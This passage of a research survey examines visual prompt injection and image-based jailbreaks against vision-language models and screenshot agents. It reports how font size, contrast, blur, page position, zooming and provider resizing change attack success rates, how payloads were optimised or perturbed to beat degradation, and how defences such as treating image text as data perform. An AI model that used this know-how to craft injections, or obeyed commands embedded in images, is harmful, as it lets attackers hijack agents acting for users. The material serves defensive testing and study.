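| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, default detail | 8.5 px | 4.3 px | 8.5 px |
| GPT-5.4, default detail | 12 px | 6.4 px | 12.8 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 12 px | 6.6 px | 13.2 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, default detail | 12 px | 12 px | 24 px |
| Any of these models, if the harness shrinks to 1,280 × 720 | 8 px | 4 px | 8 px |

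For the Claude 4.6 family, a 4K screen at a ratio of 2 gives the same result as a 1080p screen, because both screenshots exceed the limit and shrink to the same size. For Claude 4.7 and later, the 1080p screenshot is below the limit, so the 4K screenshot can stay larger and show text at 16 pixels instead of 12.

The harness can affect the size of the text a model receives as much as the model's own image limits do. Mac laptops usually capture screenshots at a device pixel ratio of 2, so a window of 1,440 × 900 CSS pixels gives a screenshot of 2,880 × 1,800. Anthropic suggests halving such screenshots as one way to keep clicks accurate. Text set at 12 CSS pixels then reaches the model at 12 image pixels, compared with about 20 if the screenshot is shrunk only as far as the current Claude limits require.

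Anthropic's sample code for resizing screenshots still uses the older limit of 1.15 megapixels, although every model that supports its current computer-use tool accepts more, as a note beside the code explains. A developer who copied the code unchanged would shrink 12-pixel text on a 4K screen to 4.5 pixels, even for a model that could accept it at 8 pixels.

A resolution reported in a paper can be just as misleading. "Screenshots at 1,280 × 720" might mean that the researchers ran a virtual display of that size, which keeps 12-pixel text at 12 pixels, or that they shrank screenshots of a 4K screen, which reduces the same text to 4 pixels. Anthropic recommends 1,280 × 720 both as a display size and as a size to shrink screenshots to.

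### Shrinking without notice

With Anthropic's earlier computer-use tools, screenshots were shrunk without warning, but developers could notice because clicks landed in the wrong place. A prompt injection tester gets no such sign if the agent never clicks on anything near the payload.

The current tool rejects oversized screenshots. This doesn't preserve more detail, but it means Anthropic does not resize the image again after the harness sends it. Claude 5.5 and later models accept only the current tool on Anthropic's own interface and on Google Cloud, but the 5.5 models still accept an earlier version on Amazon Bedrock.

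Images that reach Claude by other routes still shrink by default. Developers can mark an image so that the interface rejects the request instead of resizing the image, and the error message gives the largest size that would fit. If testers mark every image and a run finishes without the error, Anthropic did not resize any of them. With open-weight models, testers run the resizing code themselves and can save its output.

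Anthropic publishes code that calculates the exact dimensions of a resized image, but the code doesn't specify the resampling kernel that Anthropic's servers use. A tester can therefore reproduce the size of the delivered image but may not reproduce its pixels.

Anthropic compared resizing methods in its internal evaluations. Pillow's Lanczos setting, the macOS tool sips and other common algorithms, which it doesn't name, produced identical results for clicking. This is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally secure, because buttons are larger than letter strokes and an ordinary interface contains nothing designed to exploit a particular resizing kernel. Pillow's Lanczos setting applies anti-aliasing. If the other methods did too, the comparison left out the narrow kernels most vulnerable to image-scaling attacks.

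Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 was more robust to heavy downscaling than Opus 4.6, although it considers Opus the stronger reasoner. This finding also concerns clicks, but if it extends to reading, the two models could have different attack success rates on identical screenshots because one reads small text better.

File compression can damage text without changing the image's dimensions. Anthropic suggests compressing large screenshots to improve performance, but warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds. A study that reports only the resolution therefore omits a factor that can affect legibility.

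Testers who build their own tool to control all these steps may accidentally run without Anthropic's classifiers, which scan screenshots for injected instructions and are on by default only for its official tools. If attacks succeed more often with the custom tool than with the official one, the cause could be the classifiers, the image size or both.

### Zooming in

Zooming lets an agent recover detail lost in the full screenshot. In Anthropic's computer-use tool, the model specifies a rectangle on the screenshot. The harness captures that part of the screen at full resolution and scales it to fit within the usual screenshot dimensions.

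If a harness downscales a 4K screenshot to 1,280 × 720, 12-pixel text shrinks to 4 pixels. If the model then zooms in on a region a third as wide and a third as high as the screen, that region contains 1,280 × 720 device pixels, so the text appears at its original 12 pixels. Zooming recovers detail only if the screen has more pixels than the screenshot. On a 1,280 × 720 virtual display, it can enlarge the text but can't add detail.

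Developers had to turn zoom on in the previous version of Anthropic's tool, but it is on by default in the current version. Anthropic says the model uses it to read small text such as file names in a sidebar, tab titles and status-bar text. An agent that moves to the current version can therefore become able to read small text even if its screenshots stay the same size.

Zooming could make a payload legible partway through a run, but this is an inference from how the function works, since none of the providers' measurements described here involved injected text. If the inference is right, the payload's position matters as well as its size. An agent zooms in where its task requires detail, so it is more likely to enlarge small text beside the file name or price that the user asked about than the same text in a distant corner.

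The evidence that zooming helps models read comes from charts. Yasser and Abrams (2025), in *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail*, describe a custom tool that crops a region from the original image and enlarges it to the model's size limit. They tested it on Chartography, Surge AI's set of 100 questions about dense real-world charts. In runs from July 2026, accuracy rose from 29% to 73% for Claude Fable 5 and from 13% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5. The average cost per question rose from $0.08 to $0.95 for Fable 5 and from $0.02 to $0.64 for Sonnet 5, which gives developers a reason to limit zooming.

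One of Yasser and Abrams' examples suggests that lost pixels are only part of the problem. They drew a chart of 1,325 × 777 pixels, small enough for the model to receive at full size, and asked which of two lines about 8 pixels apart was higher. The model answered wrongly in 36 of 40 attempts without the zoom tool and correctly in all 40 with it, although the enlarged crops contained no detail that the original lacked. They attribute the improvement to enlargement spreading each element over more patches. The tool also gave the model several looks at the chart and more steps to reason, so enlargement may not account for the whole gain.

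If small text behaves like those lines, a payload could reach the model with every pixel intact and still be hard for the model to read. A tester can't rule this out by looking at the delivered image, because a person can read text that a model can't. Asking the model to transcribe the text tests this directly.

Anthropic also tried sending more pixels by splitting screenshots into separate tiles, but found no consistent improvement in click accuracy. This result may differ from the one for charts because clicking depends more on locating an element than on reading it.

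Some agents can zoom without a zoom function. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code to operate the computer. The Python environment it describes includes the Pillow imaging library and a function that shows the model any image, so a script could crop and enlarge part of the screen. In the JavaScript version, a script can also read the page's text without a screenshot. A tester would have to log every image and piece of text that the scripts returned to tell whether such an agent ever had a legible copy of the payload.

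Zooming also changes the scaling ratio, which image-scaling attacks depend on. Text designed to appear in the full screenshot would probably not appear when the model zoomed in, just as Lohn's hidden pictures failed at a different input size. The model would then have two versions of the same region, only one of which contained the instruction.

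## Controlled experiments on font size, contrast and blur

Provider limits determine how many pixels of a payload reach the model. Researchers test how many it needs by keeping the words the same and changing only the font size, contrast or sharpness. Attacks in these experiments usually fail when the text is tiny or heavily blurred, but they stay at nearly full strength against several models when the text is 10 or 12 pixels. The failure point varies with the model, the image and the task, so no font size is safe in general.

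### Twelve font sizes with no competing task

The broadest test of type size concerns jailbreaking, in which users try to get past a model's safety training. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) used 1,000 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a collection of prompts that use known jailbreaking techniques. They rendered each request in black on a white 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. Four models received the images with a typed message telling them to follow the text in the image. The three commercial models ran with their providers' guardrails off. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained anything useful for the harmful purpose, even among warnings.

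| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 px | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Same request as typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

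ASR was lowest at 6 pixels for all four models and levelled off at around 10 to 12. Small differences above that size probably mean little. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the 20-pixel condition twice, the second time as a baseline for their blur tests, and Qwen's ASR was 48.2% in one run and 43.4% in the other. Claude's apparent peak at 10 pixels is about as large as that difference.

The table gives font sizes in the image as sent, but the sizes the models received probably differed. Under Anthropic's documented limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have received the image at full size. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 image to 768 × 768, so the 8-pixel text would have arrived at 6 pixels if Azure, which hosted the model, applied the same rule. Smaller text also covers less of the image. A request at 6 pixels takes up about a twentieth of the area it fills at 28 pixels, so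 some of the effect could come from the text being less prominent.

These rates are weak evidence of how often an injection would work on a screenshot agent. The user wanted the model to obey the image, so the model had no other task and no reason to treat the words as content rather than instructions. GPT-4o's plateau of 6% to 8% therefore mostly reflects how often it refuses harmful requests. The drop at 6 pixels is more useful here, because refusals alone would not explain why the same request works in larger type.

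Jailbreaks succeeded more often as typed text than as images of any size against GPT-4o and Claude, but the format made almost no difference for Qwen. The drop also depended on the kind of jailbreak. Against GPT-4o, prompts containing strings of odd characters found by automated search (a method called GCG) succeeded 76.4% of the time as typed text and 4.9% as images, while prompts that another model had refined in ordinary prose (TAP) went from 71.2% to 38.4%. Odd character strings may work only if the model reads them almost exactly, though Qwen was just as susceptible to them in an image. Turning text into an image can therefore protect some models. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) reports the same result, with conditions, for injected commands in documents.

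*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested type size on GPT-4-turbo, which received only a photograph with a command written on it and no typed message. The test used eight payloads that had each worked at least 90% of the time in larger type, with 800 queries per size. The paper gives sizes as a "font scale", a multiplier that starts at 1.0, not in pixels. The number of successful attempts rose from 0 at a scale of 0.10 to 8 at 0.15, 80 at 0.20, 214 at 0.25 and 303 (37.9%) at 0.30.

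Nagaraja and colleagues put the threshold at a scale of about 0.30 and consider the attack unreliable below it. But 0.30 was the largest scale in that test, and the success rate was still climbing steeply there. The same payloads had done far better in larger type, so the success rate must keep rising somewhere above 0.30. The paper gives a multiplier but no pixel height, so readers can't compare its threshold with the 10 to 12 pixels that Balakrishnan and colleagues found.

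### Embedding distance as a measure of legibility

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict success without querying the target model. They used embedding models, which turn an image or a piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that items with similar meanings get similar vectors. If *u* is the vector for the image and *v* the vector for the same request as text, the distance between them is

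*d* = ‖ *u*/‖*u*‖ − *v*/‖*v*‖ ‖₂.

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. The distance between the two is then 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles, which here would mean that the embeddings show no similarity between the picture and the words. The average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels with the embedding model JinaCLIP, and from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 pixels with Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

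Attacks succeeded more often at shorter embedding distances. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success was −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and −0.81 to −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, where −1 would mean that success falls in a perfectly straight line as distance rises. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that embedding distance reliably predicts whether such an attack will succeed.

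Most of that relationship comes from the two smallest sizes. Without 6 and 8 pixels, the JinaCLIP correlations recalculated from the published averages are roughly −0.6 for Qwen, −0.1 for Mistral, +0.2 for GPT-4o and +0.8 for Claude. The distance keeps shrinking as legible text gets larger, but the attacks don't become more successful. Each correlation is also based on twelve averages, so it can't show which of two requests in the same type size is more likely to work.

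Degraded images provide a harder test because the type size stays at 20 pixels. Across ten conditions, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation, the JinaCLIP correlations were still between −0.72 and −0.89. However, text rotated by 90° and moderately blurred text had nearly the same distance (1.173 and 1.162), yet Mistral complied with 39.9% of the rotated requests and 73.5% of the blurred ones. Embedding distance looks useful as a low-compute warning that a payload is close to unreadable, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a model will act on a payload it can read.

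### Small type against a user's request

Chen and colleagues gave the model a competing task. In each of 100 cases, the user asked a question about a scanned document from DocVQA, a standard set of such questions, and the attacker added one line of text at the top of the scan. The attack succeeded only if the model called the exact tool the attacker wanted with the exact arguments. Describing the action without calling the tool counted as a failure.

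By default the software picked whatever font size fitted the sentence on one line. Chen and colleagues then repeated the test at fixed sizes:

| Font size | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 px | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 px | 9% | 13% | 76% |
| 12 px | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 14 px | 19% | 35% | 88% |
| 16 px | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 20 px | 32% | 42% | 65% |
| 24 px | 32% | 39% | 70% |
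| Automatic | 47% | 47% | 85% |

GPT-5.5's curve resembles those from the jailbreak test, with most of the rise between 8 and 12 pixels. Claude's keeps climbing up to 20 pixels. Gemini's fluctuates between 65% and 88% with no trend, so even the smallest type tested gave it hardly any protection. A tester who used only 8-pixel payloads would find Gemini more than ten times as vulnerable as the other two, but at the automatic size the gap is less than a factor of two.

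The jump from 24 pixels to the automatic size probably isn't due to legibility alone. Chen and colleagues refined their payloads at the automatic size, and the rates in the automatic-size row equal those of the main experiment, which suggests that they reused the same payloads at the fixed sizes. If so, the payloads had an advantage in the layout they were tuned for. A sentence in fixed 24-pixel type may also break across several lines, so its layout may differ as well as its size.

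Moving the line on the scan had as large an effect as shrinking it. Between the top and the centre of the page, the ASR fell from 47% to 18% for Claude, from 47% to 0% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 63% for Gemini. There is no obvious reason why letters in the centre would be harder for a model to read, although printed text underneath could interfere. Unless the position stays fixed, a falling ASR is therefore weak evidence that the text is illegible.

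Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used an easier competing task in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. The user asked a simple question about a photograph, such as what object it showed, and the payload told the model to give a fixed one-word answer instead. They tested twelve open-weight VLMs on 2,000 images, with text at 8, 12, 16 and 20 points, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply matched the attacker's word exactly.

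For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the ASR rose from 52.3% at 8 points to 90.5% at 20, and for LLaVA-v1.6-72B it rose from 2.0% to 68.8%. InternVL2.5-38B was less consistent, with its ASR falling from 32.0% at 16 points to 25.8% at 20. The pixel size of a point depends on how the software converts it, so these font sizes can't be matched directly to those in the other experiments either.

LLaVA-v1.6 models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters scored 0.0% at every size, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B never got above 0.3%. The smaller models transcribed the instruction well when Cheng and colleagues asked them to, so illegible text does not explain these scores. In a small preliminary test with a picture of a tiger, Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, also found that every model recognised the words written on the picture but only the larger ones followed them. Enlarging the type may therefore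 never raise the ASR for a weak model.

### Faint text

Reducing contrast had little effect as long as it stayed high. When Balakrishnan and colleagues halved the contrast of their 20-pixel text, ASR went from 18.0% to 14.9% for Claude and from 74.5% to 75.4% for Mistral. Both changes were within the noise.

Chen and colleagues tested much lower contrast. They put their line of text on a coloured strip and changed the strip's brightness in steps from 0 (solid black) to 238 (almost the colour of the page).

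| Brightness of the strip | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest contrast) | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 102 | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| 128 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| 178 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| 238 (lowest contrast) | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Gemini followed the faintest text nearly as often as the boldest, so it must have been able to read the faint text. The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret, because the models may have been unable to read the text, or may have read it and given less weight to a line that no longer looked like a banner.

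Other models also follow text that people would hardly notice. In the main experiment, Zhu wrote payloads on 500 photographs of cats and dogs, changing each pixel by no more than a set number of levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The user asked for the animal's breed, and the payload named a wrong one. With a limit of 8 levels, LLaVA-NeXT-72B gave the attacker's answer for up to 37.6% of the photographs. The figure rose to 65.4% with 16 levels and 76.6% with 32.

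Nagaraja and colleagues found a similar gradient with GPT-4-turbo. They gave the text the average colour of its background plus a set number of brightness levels. The best payload worked 64% of the time at 20 levels, 52% at 15 and 18% at 0. It presumably still worked at 0 levels because a uniform colour stands out a little on a surface that isn't quite uniform. Wording also mattered, since a shorter version of the payload worked only 41% of the time at 20 levels.

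Cheng and colleagues varied the text's opacity, meaning the share of its own colour when blended with the photograph. At 25% opacity, Qwen2.5-VL-72B still gave the attacker's answer in 49.0% of cases, compared with 90.3% at full opacity. In another test, which used their largest type, most of the models could still transcribe text that was almost completely hidden, such as text five brightness levels above a black background.

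Faint text should lose legibility faster than black text when a harness shrinks the screenshot. A 4:1 reduction that leaves thin black strokes pale but visible would cut a 20-level difference between text and background to 5. This is a calculation, since none of these experiments combined low contrast with downscaling, but it suggests that a payload hidden by faintness needs larger type to stay legible.

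### Blurring as a defence

If small or blurred payloads fail, a defender could degrade every image on purpose. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Its strength, σ, is how far the averaging spreads, in pixels. With σ = 5 on 20-pixel text, Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 18.0% to 0.7%, Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%, Qwen's from 43.4% to 25.2% and GPT-4o's from 6.0% to 2.7%. With σ = 2 the effect was slight, and Mistral still complied with 73.5% of the requests.

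The effect of a blur depends on its strength relative to the size of the letters. A blur of σ = 5 on 20-pixel text does about the same damage as σ = 2 on 8-pixel text. An attacker facing a fixed blur can therefore use larger type, if the page has room for it. The blur also makes the user's own small print on the page as unreadable as a payload of the same size, so blurring is most useful when the text the agent needs is much larger than the text an attacker can place.

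Chen and colleagues tested two forms of degradation in the setting with a competing task. One halved the image's resolution and then enlarged it back to the original size, and the other saved it as a low-quality JPEG. They compared these with defences that leave the pixels alone:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Halve the resolution and restore the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
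| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| System prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Add a separate transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Halving the resolution was the best defence for GPT-5.5 but one of the worst for Gemini. Gemini can evidently read degraded text, so instructions on how to treat the text help it more.

Chen and colleagues measured the 4% using payloads optimised for undefended models, and did not repeat the search with the halving step in place. The search tried up to 1,600 variants per case, so an attacker who ran it against the defended models would probably regain some of the lost success rate. The comparison also covers only attack rates, not how well the models still answered questions about the blurred documents.

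Part of the fall may be unrelated to blur, because finely tuned payloads are fragile. When Chen and colleagues moved finished payloads to a different document with a different question, the ASR dropped to 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. Gemini's ASR after halving, 57%, is therefore no lower than its ASR after a change of document. GPT-5.5's ASR after halving is only 4%, far below 30%, so the lost detail is more likely to have had a real effect on that model.

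Degrading only the suspicious text would spare the rest of the image. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested this on 600 images containing misleading words, such as the name of the wrong object. These words are false labels rather than commands, but they affect the model in a related way. The attacks cut the average accuracy of two open-weight VLMs from 88.92% to 57.08%. Changing only the look of the added words, by blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking them or switching their font, raised accuracy to 64.64%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.57%. The 64.64% averages five changes, so a strong enough blur might do better, but a defender who can locate the words has little reason to blur them when removal works so much better.

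Small pixel changes can also make degraded text effective again. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) used changes that left the image looking much the same to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate on heavily blurred text from 0% to 28% of 50 selected requests. A payload that looks unreadable to a person is therefore not necessarily harmless.

### Why no single pixel threshold holds

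There is no single font size below which a developer can ignore injected text, as Vohra and Xu (2026) show most directly in *Know When to Zoom*. They printed random five-character codes on small white labels, placed each label on a plain grey image with a red ring around it, and asked seven current models to read the code. They define a model's readable size as the letter height at which it reads half of the codes without error. The table gives this height in pixels of the original image, for four image widths.

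| Model and setting | 1,024 px wide | 2,048 px | 4,096 px | 8,000 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shrunk to the older Claude limits | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low resolution setting | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
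| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high detail | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Vohra and Xu measured the height of capital letters, which is about 70% of the font size in common sans-serif fonts. Capitals in 12-pixel text are about 8.6 pixels tall. In an image 4,096 pixels wide, slightly wider than a 4K screenshot, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would read this text more than half the time at its default setting and less than half the time under the older limits. Gemini 3.8 Flash would read it at its default setting but not at its low setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at high detail would read it about half the time.

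Provider resizing explains most of the growth along each row. On the two largest images, the current Claude limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones. If resizing were the only factor, the readable size would be 1.74 times as large under the older limits. The ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8,000-pixel image, but about 1.55 for both on the 4,096-pixel image, so this prediction is only approximate there.

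Resizing can't explain the whole effect. The company hosting Qwen3.8-27B doesn't resize the three smaller images, yet the text size the model needed for reading still grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them. A small label seems to be harder to read in a large image, even with a red ring pointing to it. A payload on a web page has no ring, but if it is written in ordinary words, the model can use context to guess a blurred letter, which it can't do with a random code.

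Image quality also affects how large text must be for a model to read it. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) tested more than twenty models on computer-drawn eye charts and on frames from phone videos of packaging, books and other household objects. On the charts, most models read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels, but GPT-5 needed 6.3 pixels and GPT-4o needed 7.2. On the video frames, which had motion blur and compression, accuracy began to fall at around 20 pixels. Screenshots are much more like the charts, but a payload inside a photograph, a video or a heavily compressed screenshot could need type several times larger than one in the page's own text.

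A model may also need more pixels to use text in an image than to transcribe it. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, took passages containing the answer to a question, drew them in letters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the images so that the letters covered 9, 15 or 24 pixels. Enlarging the images added image tokens per letter but no detail. On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from plain text, it transcribed the answer correctly 49% of the time at 9 pixels and 86% at 15. When it had to answer directly from the image, it was right 64% of the time at 15 pixels and needed 24 to reach 81%. When given its own transcript of the 15-pixel image as text, it was right 79% of the time.

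That gap could help explain why the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' test rose from 12% at 12 pixels to 32% at 20, even though current models easily read both sizes on a clean image of moderate size. However, Shi measured how models answered questions, not whether they obeyed commands, and the gap was small for GPT-6.1 and absent for Gemini 4. Alternatively, the larger type may have been more prominent, or the provider may have shrunk the scans. Chen and colleagues recorded whether the attack succeeded, not whether the model could transcribe the line, so their figures fit all of these explanations.

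## Experiments that separate unread commands from ignored ones

When an image attack fails, researchers need a second measurement to tell whether the model did not read the command or read it and ignored it. They ask the model to transcribe the command, send the same words as ordinary text, or change how much authority the command has without changing the image. In these experiments, models often read commands in images without following them. Illegible text explains some failures, however, and could explain up to half for at least one model.

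### Sorting failures by cause

*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 500 images with commands written in a white margin above each one. GPT-4V dropped the user's task and correctly completed the attacker's in 15.8% of cases, Gemini in 6.6%, and the other three in under 2%. Across the five models, the success rate had a correlation of 0.861 with accuracy on a separate test of reading text in images. This is weak evidence that legibility matters, because there are only five data points and the two models that read best were also the strongest overall. GPT-4V read text in images well but still obeyed the commands more often when they arrived as typed text. Adding a system prompt that told it to ignore instructions in images cut its rate to 1.8% on the same images.

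In their experiment with small pixel changes, Balakrishnan and colleagues also sorted the failed jailbreaks by the model's reply. All 50 requests had worked as typed text on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but failed as degraded images. With 6-pixel text, 35 of GPT-4o's 50 failures were reading failures and 10 were refusals. After the pixel changes, reading failures fell to 10 and refusals rose to 28. Only one attack succeeded, raising the ASR from 0% to 2%, but the main reason for failure changed from reading failures to refusals.

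Replies don't always show whether a model failed to read a command or ignored it. Claude returned nothing for 39 of the 50 heavily blurred images. The researchers counted these as reading failures, but a silent refusal would look the same.

Another approach is to test whether models can read injected text before testing whether they follow it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, overlaid bold white text on images and asked seven models to extract it. Most found it more than 80% of the time. The same models then planned actions for agents that edit pictures or handle household objects. Without defenses, the share of cases in which misleading text changed the plan ranged from 0% (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL-7B) to 11.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

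GPT-5 read the text well, but it also acted on only 3.7% of helpful notices, such as a warning that a picture was under copyright, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4o. It therefore seems to have given little weight to any text in the image, rather than recognising attacks.

### The same documents as text and as page images

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* has the most detailed comparison. The researchers planted commands in 191 documents, each with a question to answer, and gave every document to six models both as text and as page images containing the same words. The user's question and a system prompt telling the model not to trust the document were text in both cases.

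Each command specified one of three operations. "Append" adds a marker string on a new line after the answer. "Format" puts the marker and the answer on one line in a set layout. "Replace" substitutes a fixed phrase for the answer. Each cell in the table gives the ASR for text, then for images.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
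| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

Images lowered the ASR in every cell, but by very different amounts. Qwen still obeyed more than three quarters of the time in the replacing tests, so testing only appending would overstate how well page images protect it. Haiku resisted nearly everything as text, so its zeros for images are weak evidence of any effect from images.

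An inability to read the pages doesn't explain Qwen's low rates for appending and formatting. On the 46 documents where it answered the question perfectly from both text and images, it appended the marker 72.4% of the time for text and 3.4% for images. The perfect answers show that Qwen could read the passage containing the answer, but a separate test is needed to determine whether it could read the passage containing the command.

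### Transcribing, identifying and executing a command

The researchers ran that test on three models and 90 of the documents. They first asked the model to transcribe the passage containing the command word for word without executing it, then to identify the command by choosing the requested operation from four options and giving the exact target string. Finally, they asked the original question and recorded whether the model executed the command. The first three columns below show results for page images, and the last shows execution for text.

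| Model and operation | Transcribed | Identified | Executed | Executed as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72.0% | 24.4% | 2.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.6% | 48.9% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.8% | 64.4% | 0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 36.6% | 85.6% | 2.2% | 30.0% |
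| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1% | 91.1% | 37.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.8% | 93.3% | 57.8% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 95.6% | 98.9% | 0% | 26.7% |

Subtracting the execution rate from the transcription rate gives a rough minimum for how often a model could read a command but did not follow it. With appending, this minimum is 53% of documents for Gemini, and illegibility could account for at most the 9% that it failed to transcribe. GPT-5-nano could read at least 52% of the appended commands and executed none, so it may not have been able to read up to 48%.

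The true share of unread commands is probably smaller, because the reading tests can fail for other reasons. When Qwen received the replace commands as plain text, where legibility was not a problem, it transcribed only 1 of 90 (1.1%) and obeyed the other 89. Qwen also identified only 8.9% of the append commands as text, but executed 73.2% of them. The choice of test also matters a lot, since GPT-5-nano transcribed 36.6% of the replace commands in images but correctly identified 85.6%.

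To separate the effect of the words from the effect of presenting them as an image, the researchers also ran optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters, on the pages with append and format commands and gave Qwen the transcripts as text. Despite recognition errors, Qwen executed 41.8% of the commands in the transcripts, compared with 1.1% in the images and 71.0% in the original text. Correcting the errors inside the command raised execution by only 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

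Another test kept the page the same and varied the user's typed message, which either prohibited or permitted the operation requested in the document without repeating what it was. With permission, Gemini executed the append and format commands in images 100% of the time, so it must have been able to read them all. Permission also markedly increased how often Qwen complied with commands in images. GPT-5-nano almost always complied when the document was text, but far less often when it was an image, even with permission. Reluctance to obey untrusted text cannot easily explain that gap, so GPT-5-nano is the model whose failures are most likely to include reading problems.

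Qwen's weights are public, so the researchers could examine where the command sits inside the model. They blocked the rest of the input, and the model's answer, from drawing on the positions that held the command. Execution fell to zero when the command was text but hardly changed when it was in an image, going from 53.1% to 46.9% for appending and from 79.2% to 76.0% for formatting. The model stopped executing commands in images only when the researchers blocked the whole page. The vision encoder processes the page as a unit before passing it to the language model, which spreads the command into the surrounding parts of the image. Masking the command's region after encoding would therefore probably fail as a defence, at least for Qwen, but erasing the command from the pixels beforehand would avoid this problem.

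### Running a transcription check

When testers ask a model to transcribe the text in the delivered image, the wording of the question matters. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) built a transcription check for models that guard web agents by flagging suspicious text in screenshots. The check draws a box on the screenshot and asks the model to transcribe what is inside. Code then compares the transcript with the text the model had quoted as evidence and accepts a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1. The check avoids a yes-or-no question because models tend to answer "yes", and it leaves the expected text out of the prompt because a model can copy it.

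Their results also show that a correct alarm doesn't prove the model read the command. On 9,954 pairs of a user instruction and a web screenshot, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout ranked attacks above harmless pages almost equally well, with average precision of 0.752 and 0.751. But Qwen both flagged the attack and pointed to the right text in 42.6% of cases, while Llama did so in 4.7%. Some of Llama's errors may come from poor coordinates, but a model can also raise an alarm just because a page looks suspicious.

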